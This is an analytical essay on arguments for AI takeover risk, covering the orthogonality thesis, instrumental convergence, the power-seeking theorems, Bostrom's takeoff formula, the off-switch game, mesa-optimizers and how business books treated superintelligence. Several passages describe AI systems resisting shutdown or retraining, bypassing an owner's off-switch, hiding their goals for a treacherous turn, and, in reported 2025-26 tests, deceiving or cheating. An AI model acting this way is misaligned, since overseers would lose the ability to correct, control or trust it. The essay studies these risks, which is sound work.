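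### Paperclips and the orthogonality thesis

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, so the thesis is not about wisdom or moral insight. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who dreads future pain as most people do, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

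Many people first object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then want to do it. Bostrom's first reply draws on the philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and still go on making paperclips. Bostrom also gave arguments that don't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate, a strong enough desire could override them, and a machine might plan very well while lacking whatever faculty people use to grasp moral facts. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defended a narrower claim, that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal can exist, both as mathematical ideals that no real computer could run and as physically possible machines.

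Bostrom also qualified his thesis in ways that retellings rarely mention. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote he added that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and that it might be very hard in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), John Danaher pointed out that Bostrom's replies to critics also assume that makers could program a machine with final goals that never change and override everything else. Danaher stressed that this was a claim about what is possible.

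In the paperclip story, the claim that a machine could have such a goal becomes, almost unnoticed, a claim that it would. Bostrom contributed somewhat to this shift when he wrote in 2012 that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That looked reasonable when people expected programmers to write goals by hand. It looks much less so now that companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on enormous quantities of human writing, since counting grains of sand would be an odd goal for such a model.

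*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and denies that the thesis applies to language models. It argues that a model learning to imitate human reasoning picks up the values in that reasoning along with the facts, because a good answer usually has to be both correct and acceptable. It also argues that such a model chooses steps that seem plausible to it, rather than every step that could in principle serve its goal. Turning the planet into paperclips would not seem plausible to such a model.

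This is a good argument about how models behave by default, and it makes the paperclip maker a poor picture of them. It does not refute the thesis, which nobody offered as a forecast. It also leaves open how far further training could move a model's behaviour away from the values in its original training text. A model may have accurate knowledge of what people think is good without being guided by it, as a con artist does.

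### The coffee robot and instrumental convergence

The second claim explains why a harmless goal might not keep a machine harmless. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a conference volume in 2008), Omohundro argued that intelligent systems would show certain "drives" and that designers would have to take care to prevent harm. Bostrom adopted the idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests that the machine feels a craving. He pointed out that people have no drive to fill in their tax returns, although doing so helps with many other aims. Barrat, however, describes a machine desperate to get out of its prison, which again suggests a craving.

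The best known of these shared intermediate goals is survival, which Russell's coffee robot illustrates. But Bostrom thought that preserving one's final goals was in a sense more fundamental. A program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as something with the same goals carries on. The coffee robot is therefore a slightly misleading guide to what to watch for, since an AI system might accept its own shutdown and still resist retraining.

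Even an agent's tendency to protect its goals has exceptions, and Bostrom listed several. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or discard part of them because storing them takes more resources than they are likely to be worth. The popular books give little space to such cases, which conflict with their picture of a machine that never gives up its goals.

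The more important gap lies between finding something useful and pursuing it at any price. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would in fact pursue power.
3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

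The first claim is close to obvious. The second does not follow from it, because agents usually have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with much of what he wants, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The third claim is far stronger still, and a takeover story needs it. Barrat and Bostrom mostly reach it by giving the machine a single goal, which makes the step from the first claim to the third short. If the machine has several goals, the story needs an argument that they give human beings too little weight, and the paperclip maker example cannot be used to show this.

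### What the power-seeking theorems prove

After the books appeared, the computer scientists Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace the informal argument with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper that reached a major conference in 2021. They studied an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measured it by how well the agent could do from a given state, on average, over many possible sets of rewards.

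Suppose, for example, that each state has a uniformly random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so it collects an average of ½ per step. An agent in a room with two states can stay in whichever has the higher reward, so it averages ⅔. The second agent has more power because it can choose between states.

The main results concern what is best under "most" goals, counted by taking any set of rewards and shuffling which state gets which reward. In the toy world that Turner and colleagues used, the agent can shut down or go into one of two rooms, and avoiding shutdown is best under at least half of the shuffles. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised the figure to at least three quarters. Roughly, this is because the agent can stay for ever in any of four states and only one of them is shutdown,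 so the best reward will usually be elsewhere. In the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single final screen and staying alive leads to thousands of other possibilities, perhaps one set of rewards in a million would favour dying at once.

A theorem supports the coffee robot example, but its assumptions are demanding. The agent must behave optimally, which trained systems rarely do, and its world must be finite and essentially fully visible to it. In the main results, the agent must also care mostly about the long run. The theorem's claim about "most" goals counts every way of shuffling rewards among states equally, whereas engineers do not choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this last problem, and they show that in some environments gathering power can be a detour for most goals. They conjecture that optimal agents would hoard resources at the expense of others,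 and they caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power.

Thorstad objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting states. Suppose the designers replace the shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in each of which it does something like counting sheep. Dreamland offers more options than either room, so by the same theorem most sets of rewards would send the agent there to stay. If that is right, the danger is absurdly easy to remove. If a clever agent would instead see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour, and the result about shutdown loses its force too.

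His other main objection is about where goals come from. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. Someone could swap those two values on paper, but that does not show that he might easily have grown up with them swapped. The same goes for a machine with a decent capacity to learn values and reasonably good training. The argument is persuasive if the training is reasonably good, but the writers who warn of takeover doubt that it will be.

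Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. Using a more general model, in which an agent may value final outcomes in any way, he finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. But it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants, and in those cases the idea predicts nothing. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The books' superintelligences fit that description, but today's AI agents, which run errands and write software, mostly don't. Tarsney's position seems to me the fairest summary of where the claim stands.

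### The Busy Child and the takeoff formula

How quickly a machine could reach that position was the subject of a short formula in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

**rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. At first people supply the effort. If their number and recalcitrance both stay the same, intelligence rises at a constant rate and there is no intelligence explosion. This changes when the system does most of the work on itself, because the effort then grows with its intelligence.

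If the system's level, *I*, starts at 1 and the system supplies all the effort, optimisation power also equals *I*. With time in years and recalcitrance fixed at 1, the rate of improvement is *I*, so the system's level grows exponentially, doubling about every eight months. If recalcitrance equals *I*, the rate is *I* ÷ *I*, or 1, and the system gains one unit a year. If recalcitrance equals *I*², the rate is 1 ÷ *I*, which falls as the system improves.

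| Recalcitrance | Level after 5 years | Level after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 148 | 22,026 |
| Rises with the square root of the level | 12 | 36 |
| Rises in step with the level | 6 | 11 |
| Rises with the square of the level | 3.3 | 4.6 |

In every row the machine improves itself and gets better at doing so, but only the first row looks like an intelligence explosion. Growth would be even faster if recalcitrance fell as the level rose. If recalcitrance were 1 ÷ *I*, the formula would give an infinite level after exactly one year, so it would stop being valid before then.

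Barrat's Busy Child rewrites itself as easily the last time as the first. Bostrom did discuss resistance to further improvement, and gave reasons why it might be low at the critical moment, such as a large stock of existing computers that a better program could use at once. Popular accounts tend to include only the feedback. Even *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a careful academic summary, describes a cycle in which each improvement makes the next one easier, without mentioning that the next one may also be a harder problem.

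The formula helps show what people disagree about, but it cannot settle the disagreement. Intelligence has no standard unit, and growth that is steady on one scale can be explosive on another. Recalcitrance is also hard to measure separately from the progress it is supposed to explain. By 2026 the leading laboratories had handed a growing share of AI research to AI systems, so the feedback is no longer hypothetical, but it is still unclear which row of the table describes it.

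### The robot that accepts its off-switch

Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Russell's coffee robot is an objection to that plan, and Russell also helped work out a reply. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which he wrote with colleagues including Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, describes a robot whose goal is to do whatever is best for its owner, but which does not know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the owner decide whether to switch it off.

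*Human Compatible* illustrates the idea with a numerical example. A robot estimates that the value to its owner of some action, such as booking an expensive hotel, is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and +60.

- Acting at once is worth the average of the range, which is (−40 + 60) ÷ 2 = 10.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 18. The range is 100 wide and 60 of it lies above zero, so there is a 60 percent chance that the owner likes the plan. In that case its average value is 30, and the owner lets the robot go ahead. In the other 40 percent of cases the owner presses the switch and the result is 0. The total is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

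The extra 8 is the expected loss that the owner prevents, a 40 percent chance of losing 20 on average. The robot gains by leaving the switch alone because it learns from the owner's decision. If the switch went off at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and would do better to disable it.

Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth 10. Deferring to an owner who never makes mistakes is also worth 10, so the robot gains nothing by waiting. If the owner has a one in ten chance of pressing the switch by mistake, deferring is worth 9, and the robot prefers to bypass the owner. It will do so just as readily when its certainty is misplaced and the action is a disaster, as in the story of Midas.

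An uncertain robot can tolerate some mistakes by its owner. In the hotel example, if the owner chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whatever the stakes, deferring is worth 18 − 26*e*. That equals 10, the value of acting at once, when *e* is about 31 percent, and above that the robot should ignore its owner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic pattern, in which people err mostly when little is at stake, and found the same kind of trade-off. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to put a big red off-switch within the child's reach.

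Designers also can't just make the robot as unsure as possible. A robot with too little confidence in its own estimates proposes the wrong actions and is not much use, and the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. The proof assumes that the owner's decision is the robot's only source of information. Otherwise the robot might disable the switch, get the information another way, and then decide for itself.

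Russell's book conveys the central result accurately, and the mathematics is correct. Most of the difficulty is in the opening assumption that the robot wants what is best for its owner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could assume this, but a company building a real system has to make it true.

### Goals that nobody wrote

The story of Midas, who got what he asked for, fits a machine whose makers write down its objective. In most of the examples in the warning books, somebody likewise tells the machine to make paperclips, cure cancer or fix the oceans, and it follows the instruction too literally. Engineers do encounter this problem. Thorstad cites an agent in a simple simulation that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the tomatoes.

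Developers of modern AI systems choose a way of scoring a system's behaviour, and an automatic procedure adjusts a very large number of internal numerical settings, called weights, until the score improves. The developers do not write a goal into the system, so any goal it ends up with comes from this process. The score does not determine that goal, because different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training.

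Another of Thorstad's examples shows the difference. Researchers trained an agent in a game to open chests with keys. It learned to value collecting keys as well, and when it was later placed where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. The researchers had correctly rewarded it for opening chests, not for collecting keys, so a better-worded wish would not have helped.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the problem its standard vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training searches for a program that scores well, and that program may itself search for ways to reach an objective, in which case they called it a "mesa-optimizer". Its objective may differ from the training objective, and they called the task of making the two match "inner alignment". Choosing the right training objective is "outer alignment", which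 is roughly the problem of King Midas. They described the work as speculative and noted that mesa-optimizers are not a concern if they are unlikely to arise. They added that if engineers can prevent them, a system that does not optimise at all may be safer than one with a carefully matched objective.

The warning authors had some excuse for missing this, since three of the four books came out before 2019 and Russell's appeared only a few months after the paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Still, the omission affects their remedies. Russell tells developers what a machine's objective should be, and his proof about the off-switch holds for a machine that has that objective. It does not apply if training produces a machine with a different objective that behaves the same way in the laboratory. Bostrom's treacherous turn, however, becomes easier to explain, because it can happen even if developers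 choose the goal well. The older picture was still in use in 2025, when Swoboda and colleagues began their account of the standard argument with the difficulty of saying exactly what people want, using Midas as the example.

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about more capable systems from the keys and chests, because a model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge has met far more situations than a simple game-playing agent and should misunderstand fewer of them. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its cancer research, as in Russell's example. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence against the idea that a capable machine would take every instruction literally, but it is much weaker evidence about learned goals, because a model planning a treacherous turn would give the same answer.

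### The argument rebuilt in 2025

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had long campaigned about the danger, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a popular book centred on learned goals. They start from the fact that developers cannot interpret the billions or trillions of weights in a modern system. When one chatbot threatened a reporter and another called itself "MechaHitler", engineers could not correct a faulty line of code, because no such line existed.

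Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that training tends to produce systems that try to achieve things, because such systems succeed more often and training rewards success. Developers can select for this general competence but, in their view, cannot choose what the system will try to achieve. They call it "vanishingly unlikely" that the system's goals will match human values. The book then returns to the older argument that a superintelligence would not care about people but would want the resources they need. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody can predict how it would win, just as a player facing the chess program Stockfish can predict the result but not the moves.

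In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, nobody has to choose a foolish goal, which avoids the weakness of the paperclip maker example. Their version also leads to a different remedy. Bostrom wanted researchers to solve the control problem first, and Russell offered them a new design. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt large-scale development of general AI everywhere, perhaps with exceptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

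The argument is weakest in the step from "not exactly what we intended" to "fatal". Thorstad gives the example of a machine that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea. Its goals are misaligned, but they are no cause for worry. A takeover requires a machine that gives human control far too little weight, or that values something else so much that it outweighs everything people care about. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in effect that only a tiny part of the enormous range of possible goals is acceptable. This resembles the counting argument in the power-seeking theorems and faces the same objection, that training on human writing does not pick goals at random from all possible goals.

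Other writers have described AI catastrophes that don't involve superintelligence. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that nobody builds an insatiable paperclip maker. Even so, cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance, unemployment and easier access to biological weapons might make one another worse until their combined effects became irreversible. Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to study. This scenario is closer to Tegmark's opening story, in which power becomes concentrated among a few people, than to anything in Barrat.

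### The evidence so far

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and outside researchers repeatedly found in tests that models deceived people, cheated on tasks or resisted correction. Most models do ordinary work without behaving this way. The results show that training does not reliably produce the behaviour developers want, but not that a model has a lasting goal of its own, let alone one that would lead it to seize power.

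Thorstad thinks that no known case of a machine learning the wrong goal comes close to what a takeover would require, and that many of the examples depend on very simple systems. He also accepts that dangerous goals could be hard to spot, because researchers still struggle to interpret even current models and a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to reveal it. In 2014, Danaher saw the same difficulty in Bostrom's treacherous turn. The lack of a catastrophic example is therefore only modestly reassuring, since we would not see one from a machine that hid its goals well.

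## What did business books tell their readers about superintelligence?

Business books discussed the same machines as Barrat and Bostrom, and most also predicted that progress would speed up, but they focused mainly on who would still have a job. *The Second Machine Age*, by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, came out in January 2014, half a year before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and is a good example of how a book about the economy dealt with takeover.

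Brynjolfsson and McAfee base their argument on two ideas, "bounty" and "spread". Bounty is growth in the amount, variety and quality of what people can buy, along with falling prices. Spread is the widening gap between people who benefit from technological change and people who don't. Tax-preparation software adds to both, because it costs almost nothing to copy and its owners can sell it to millions of people who used to pay an accountant more, while accountants lose business. Average income can rise even if most people's incomes do not.

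To explain why this should happen quickly, Brynjolfsson and McAfee retell the story of the inventor of chess, who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, and twice as many on each square after that. The first half of the board takes a large field's worth of rice, and the second half would ruin the emperor. If computing power has doubled every eighteen months since 1958, the thirty-second doubling came in 2006, so readers in 2014 were already on the second half. A review on the website Law & Liberty pointed out that Kurzweil relied on the same trend in computer chips. He concluded from it that machines would surpass the human brain, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee had to explain why they did not reach the same conclusion.

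### About one percent of a book

Their explanation comes in the closing chapter, under the heading "Is the Singularity Near?", and takes up two or three of the book's roughly 250 pages of main text. The dystopia is that of *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and the utopia is people uploading their minds and joining the machines. They write "We honestly don't know" about how plausible either is, and add that there is still a long way to go.

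*The Second Machine Age* describes a dystopia in which machines become conscious and turn on people because they resent how people have treated them. The technical argument for the danger requires only a capable system with a goal that conflicts with ours, not consciousness or resentment. A reader who decided that computers will never become conscious could therefore feel safe for an irrelevant reason.

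*The Second Machine Age* bases its doubts on the fact that Watson and driverless cars do human things without working as humans do. It quotes the speech-recognition pioneer Frederick Jelinek, who said that airplanes don't flap their wings. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks Watson is becoming a person, but a poor answer to the books that warn of machine takeover, because airplanes outfly birds without flapping. Martin Ford attributes the same comparison to optimists about human-level AI, who use it to argue that engineers can build a mind without copying the brain.

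In the same chapter, Brynjolfsson and McAfee list "genuine existential risks" among the dangers that go beyond economics, and they discuss how accidents spread through tightly connected systems. But they do not connect these risks to machines that pursue the wrong goal.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Foreign Affairs* essay the following year, *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, came closer to the subject of superintelligence without quite raising it. The essay compares workers with the horses that engines replaced. Russell would later make a similar comparison with gorillas. The economists are reassured by the differences, since people, unlike horses, can own capital and vote themselves a share of the wealth. That is a reasonable reply to the fear of unemployment, but like every remedy for inequality, it assumes that voting will still decide what happens, and a machine takeover would end that.

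### Ford's chapter on the singularity

Ford's *Rise of the Robots* (2015) devotes one of its ten chapters to superintelligence. The book starts from exponential growth, and its introduction asks readers to imagine a car that sets off at 5 miles an hour and doubles its speed every minute. After 27 doublings, about as many as computing power had gone through since the first integrated circuit in 1958, the car is travelling at 671 million miles an hour. Ford doesn't mention that this is slightly faster than light. The example therefore also illustrates that doublings eventually meet a limit.

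Ford's case about jobs does not depend on general AI. He argues that a job is at risk if it is predictable, so that another person could learn it by studying a record of everything its holder has done. A learning program needs the same kind of record. He therefore thinks a long education offers little protection, and gives the example of radiologists, who train for at least thirteen years after high school and then spend their days interpreting images.

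The later chapter, which a textbook reprints in adapted form as *Super-Intelligence and the Singularity*, opens with a May 2014 newspaper article by the physicist Stephen Hawking and three co-authors, including Russell and Tegmark. They warned that dismissing very intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". Ford then explains, more clearly than Brynjolfsson and McAfee or Kaplan did, that all working AI at the time was narrow, and that narrow AI is enough to take someone's job because a computer "only needs to do the specific things you are paid to do".

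Ford explains the intelligence explosion fairly, but he says AI researchers generally accept that a machine of human ability would start improving its own design. This overstates the agreement, since the American researchers' panel of 2008 and 2009 had doubts. Ford also reports Barrat's informal survey of about two hundred people working on general AI, in which 42 percent expected general AI by 2030, another 25 percent expected it by 2050, and 2 percent thought it would never come. People who choose to work on general AI are likely to think it possible, so the survey is weak evidence of what the wider field believes.

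Ford thinks something like the singularity is possible but "far from inevitable". Much of the chapter describes the odd hopes and habits of its believers, including Kurzweil's hope of bringing back his dead father with DNA and nanotechnology, and his two hundred pills and supplements a day. Ford suggests dropping the talk of immortality and keeping only the idea of a period of dramatic disruption. That is sensible, but readers still learn about superintelligence largely through its least persuasive advocates.

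Ford was more dismissive in interviews than on the page. In *Will the Rise of The Robots Implode the World Economy?* (Worrall, 2015), he called Hawking's warning of extinction "definitely science fiction". He told the consultancy Roland Berger, in *The rise of artificial intelligence and the idea of singularity* (2018), that he did not spend much time worrying about the singularity and was more concerned about jobs, privacy, autonomous weapons and hacking. Ford also took part in a conversation on automation at the White House in July 2016, and his website later listed the topics as unemployment, basic income and "even the potential threat of superintelligent AI".

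### Kaplan, Lee and the economists of prediction

Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist and serial entrepreneur, was the bluntest of these writers. The Carnegie Council's *Humans Need Not Apply* (2016) records his January 2016 talk in New York about his 2015 book of the same name. When a questioner asked about machines with an IQ of 6,000 and the fears of Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk, Kaplan called the whole idea "complete nonsense".

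Kaplan argues that "artificial intelligence" is a misleading name for automation. In the 1940s people thought adding machines were intelligent because people needed intelligence to do the same sums, and nobody thinks so now. He says that a machine that translates by finding patterns in millions of texts understands nothing, and that an IQ for machines is meaningless. He is no more worried about a program that outperforms him than about a car that goes faster than he can run.

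Kaplan is right about IQ, and the same objection counts against Barrat's Busy Child. His comparison with the car is weaker. A car does one thing and goes where the driver steers it, whereas the warning books were about a system that could do many things and might not obey. Kaplan recognized this difference, adding that nobody was seeing a generalization of such abilities. That was true of the machines of 2016, but he used it to dismiss a claim about later ones.

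Consciousness also comes up again in Kaplan, who promised his audience that a laundry-folding robot would never wake up and decide that it would rather play in the concert halls of Europe. Bostrom would agree, but he would worry about a very capable robot whose only goal is folded laundry.

According to the summary service getAbstract, Kaplan envisions in *Humans Need Not Apply* "artificial persons" that the law recognises and that own assets. Such machines could come to control a great deal without breaking a law or being conscious. That is arguably a slow takeover, but Kaplan's concern was economic, and a review by the bookseller Porchlight Books, *Humans Need Not Apply* (2015), presented the book that way.

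Kai-Fu Lee, who had run Google in China before becoming an investor, understood the takeover argument better. In the chapter "Utopia, Dystopia, and the Real AI Crisis" of *AI Superpowers* (Lee, 2018), he correctly explains that most of the pessimists fear a machine that pursues a goal such as reversing global warming and removes people because they are in the way, rather than robots that turn evil.

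Lee sets superintelligence aside because he considers it too distant. In a passage quoted in a review by the organisation AI and Faith, he writes that no known algorithm leads to AGI, which is "many decades, if not centuries, away" and may never arrive. But he expected it to be technically possible to automate 40 to 50 percent of American jobs within ten to twenty years. The blog Mal Warwick on Books quotes his conclusion that the "real underlying threat" is social disorder and political collapse caused by unemployment and inequality. In an interview with the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he also named a psychological crisis, as displaced workers question their purpose.

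In *Prediction Machines* (2018), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb treat AI as a drop in the price of prediction. When prediction gets cheaper, firms use more of it, and human judgement about what to do with the predictions becomes more valuable. They cite the Hawking article in the first note to the second chapter and return to superintelligence at the end of the book. There they say they are in no position to settle the question and do not agree about it among themselves. They also think economists are well placed to study it, because economic models have always assumed agents far more rational than people.

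Gans took that idea seriously in a working paper of the same year, *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. He considered a paperclip maker that could gain power only by switching on a second AI specialised in gaining it. The second AI might turn against the paperclip maker, which would then have a control problem of its own. A rational paperclip maker might therefore leave the second AI switched off. The argument is clever, but it fails if the machine can solve the control problem or improve itself without creating a separate agent. Still, Gans examined how a machine might take power, which the rest of the genre did not attempt.

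### Why takeover stayed an aside

The five books look more alike when their remedies stand beside what they say about superintelligence.

| Book | Why the authors set superintelligence aside | What they want done |
|---|---|---|
| *The Second Machine Age* | Nobody knows, and there is a long way to go | Better schools, more start-ups, larger tax credits for low-paid workers, later a negative income tax |
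| *Rise of the Robots* | Possible, but narrow AI is already enough to cause a crisis | A guaranteed basic income |
| *Humans Need Not Apply* | A confusion about the word "intelligence" | Job mortgages, a negative income tax or basic income |
| *AI Superpowers* | Decades or centuries away, if ever | Public pay for care, community work and study |
| *Prediction Machines* | The authors disagree among themselves | Firms should reorganise work around cheap prediction |

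Most of these remedies are older than the books. Under a negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman made famous, the state pays people who earn less than some threshold. If the threshold is $30,000 and the rate is 50%, someone who earns $10,000 gets half the difference, $10,000, and ends up with $20,000. Brynjolfsson and McAfee preferred this to a basic income because it keeps a reward for working, and they thought people need work for more than money.

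Kaplan's job mortgage also borrows from Friedman. A private lender pays for someone's training, and the borrower repays the loan only from a limited share of later earnings. The lender loses money if the training leads nowhere, so it will pay to train nurses when hospitals are short of them and refuse to train more lawyers when there are already enough. Kaplan also favoured a basic income, and argued that it could be funded without taking today's wealth from the rich. He estimated that the American economy doubles every forty years, growing about 1.75 percent a year, so a country could share out the new wealth instead.

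Economists know how to write proposals like these, and ministers can adopt them. In 2014 there were no comparable proposals for preventing a takeover. The only remedy was research that hardly anyone was doing, which was of little use to a manager planning next year's budget or a parent choosing a college for a child. Government reports on AI would soon emphasise jobs over takeover too.

Some of the reluctance came from experience. Kaplan had lived through the enthusiasm for expert systems, programs of the 1980s that applied rules collected from human specialists, and he told his audience in New York that he had heard the same argument then. Ford quotes Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, as saying that AI had "died" about four times in five decades because of wild claims. A writer who wanted executives to take a forecast about truck drivers seriously therefore had good reason to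 avoid the singularity.

Brynjolfsson also knew of the change that made the control problem harder. In *Five Questions for Erik Brynjolfsson*, he told the science magazine Undark that programmers once had to know every step they wanted a machine to take, but that machines now learn to do things nobody can fully spell out. He thought this explained why AI was suddenly "over-delivering". It is also why nobody can look up a modern system's goals in its code.

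### "We don't know, and it is far off"

Not knowing whether something will happen is no reason to ignore it. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Michael Bess (2020) starts from almost the same position as Brynjolfsson and McAfee, that nobody knows for sure whether people can build a superintelligent machine. But he goes on to argue that humanity should refrain from building one, and asks what to do if it builds one anyway.

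Business authors did not know what would happen to jobs either. In 2015 Ford found it easy to imagine machines doing nearly all of radiology in the not too distant future. Radiologists were still working in 2026, often with help from AI. According to the World Economic Forum's *Will we see a ‘rise of the robots’?* (2015), Ford also said that no job is certain to be safe 50 or more years ahead. Despite this uncertainty and the long horizon, he proposed a basic income straight away.

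The second half is stronger, since doing something too early can waste money. How early is too early depends on how long the preparation takes. The expert survey that Bostrom relied on gave a one in ten chance of human-level AI by 2022 and an even chance by 2040. If learning to control such a machine takes eight years, someone who started in 2014 would have had a one in ten chance of finishing too late. If it takes twenty-six years, the chance rises to one in two. Anyone who waited until the machine no longer seemed far off would have faced worse odds in either case. Lee's dates make waiting much less risky, but he offered them without a method, and he would have had to be very sure of them to justify waiting.

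The best defence of waiting, which these books did not quite make, is that nobody in 2014 knew what a powerful AI system would look like, so early work risked solving the wrong problem. Some of it did, because much of the early thinking assumed that programmers would write a machine's goals by hand. Schooling does some good even if the robots never arrive. These are fair reasons to spend far more on schools than on the control problem, but they do not justify spending almost nothing on it, when a few dozen more researchers would have cost very little.

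Lee's timeline has held up poorly. In 2020 he wrote for Project Syndicate that he could not rule out AGI and superintelligence but thought they were many decades away. The hurdles he listed included common sense, planning, understanding language, working across many subjects and learning from a few examples. He added that emotionally intelligent machines would need self-awareness, love and an appreciation of beauty. By 2026 AI systems could do most of the things on the first list well enough for companies to give them long pieces of work. It is unclear whether they have any of the qualities on the second list, but a takeover would not require them.

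### The same authors in 2025 and 2026

Ford brought out a new edition of *Rise of the Robots* in June 2026. In *A new edition of “Rise of the Robots” will be available*, Ford (2026) says he has updated the book extensively to cover generative AI and robotics and their effects on the economy and the job market. The announcement does not mention superintelligence. In the publisher's description of *Rise of the Robots* (Ford, 2026), the danger is still "catastrophic levels of inequality and economic insecurity", and more training and education "aren't going to work", which directly contradicts the remedy that Brynjolfsson and McAfee put first.

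The clearest change came in September 2025, when two economists on the list, Brynjolfsson and Agrawal, published *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* with the economist Anton Korinek. In it, they ask economists to prepare for AI that could remake the whole economy, and they set out nine challenges. These include growth and income distribution, as one would expect from the two men's earlier books, but also safety risks and the question of who will hold the power to make decisions.

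## How did promises of abundance sit beside the danger?

The business authors promised modest gains, with more "bounty" for everyone if governments shared it out. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and the journalist Steven Kotler promised far more. Their *Abundance* (2012) opens with aluminium, which cost more than gold in the mid-nineteenth century although it is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust. Napoleon III gave his most honoured guests aluminium cutlery and the others gold. In the 1880s chemists learned to extract the metal with electricity, and people now wrap sandwiches in it. Diamandis and Kotler conclude that resources are often scarce because they are hard to reach. The Earth has plenty of water, for example, but nearly all of it is salty or frozen.

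### The case for abundance

In *We Are as Gods*, the latest sequel to *Abundance*, Diamandis and Kotler (2026) define an exponential technology as one whose performance keeps doubling while its price falls. *Abundance* (2012) extends this pattern from chips to medicine, energy and food. The Christian Science Monitor's review quotes the book's goal of a world in which nine billion people have clean water, good food, housing, schooling, medical care and clean energy. O'Dea (2012), reviewing the book for the National Space Society, gave the deadline as 25 years, or about 2037.

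The argument works best for things that consist mostly of information. Kotler and Diamandis write in *Technology Solved Scarcity* that the number of people online rose from 2.4 billion in 2012 to more than 5.5 billion in 2025, and that over two billion people have gained safe drinking water in the past two decades. Those are large gains, but the price of water pipes does not halve every two years. They also say that more than seven billion people own smartphones. That exceeds their figure for people online, so they have probably counted phones or subscriptions. They value a phone's functions at $7.1 million in 1980s prices and conclude that nearly seven billion people have become multimillionaires, but phone owners cannot spend that sum on other things, such as a hospital bill.

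The updated *Abundance* (Diamandis and Kotler, 2014) puts the dangers in a twelve-page appendix, after fifty pages of reference data. The appendix starts from Joy's 2000 article and covers bioterrorism, cybercrime and jobs lost to robots, but not a machine that takes control. Two chapter titles, "Ray Kurzweil and the Go-Fast Button" and "The Singularity Is Nearer", make it clear that Diamandis and Kotler sided with Kurzweil in his old argument with Joy.

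Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind*, also from 2012, answers the fear of takeover more directly. Kurzweil describes the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, as about 300 million pattern recognisers stacked in levels. Low levels pick out the strokes of a letter, higher ones recognise words, and the highest deal with things like irony. A larger neocortex gave our ancestors language, so Kurzweil expects another such leap from connecting the brain to artificial recognisers in data centres. He thinks we have already begun to make this connection. When Wikipedia shut down for a day in January 2012 to protest a bill in Congress, he felt as if part of his brain had gone on strike.

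The control problem could remain inside a person even if people merged with the machines and left nobody for them to take over from. If someone connected a brain's 300 million biological recognisers to 300 billion artificial ones, the brain would supply about a tenth of one percent of the whole, and it is hard to see why its wishes should prevail. A company would presumably own the data centre that ran the artificial recognisers.

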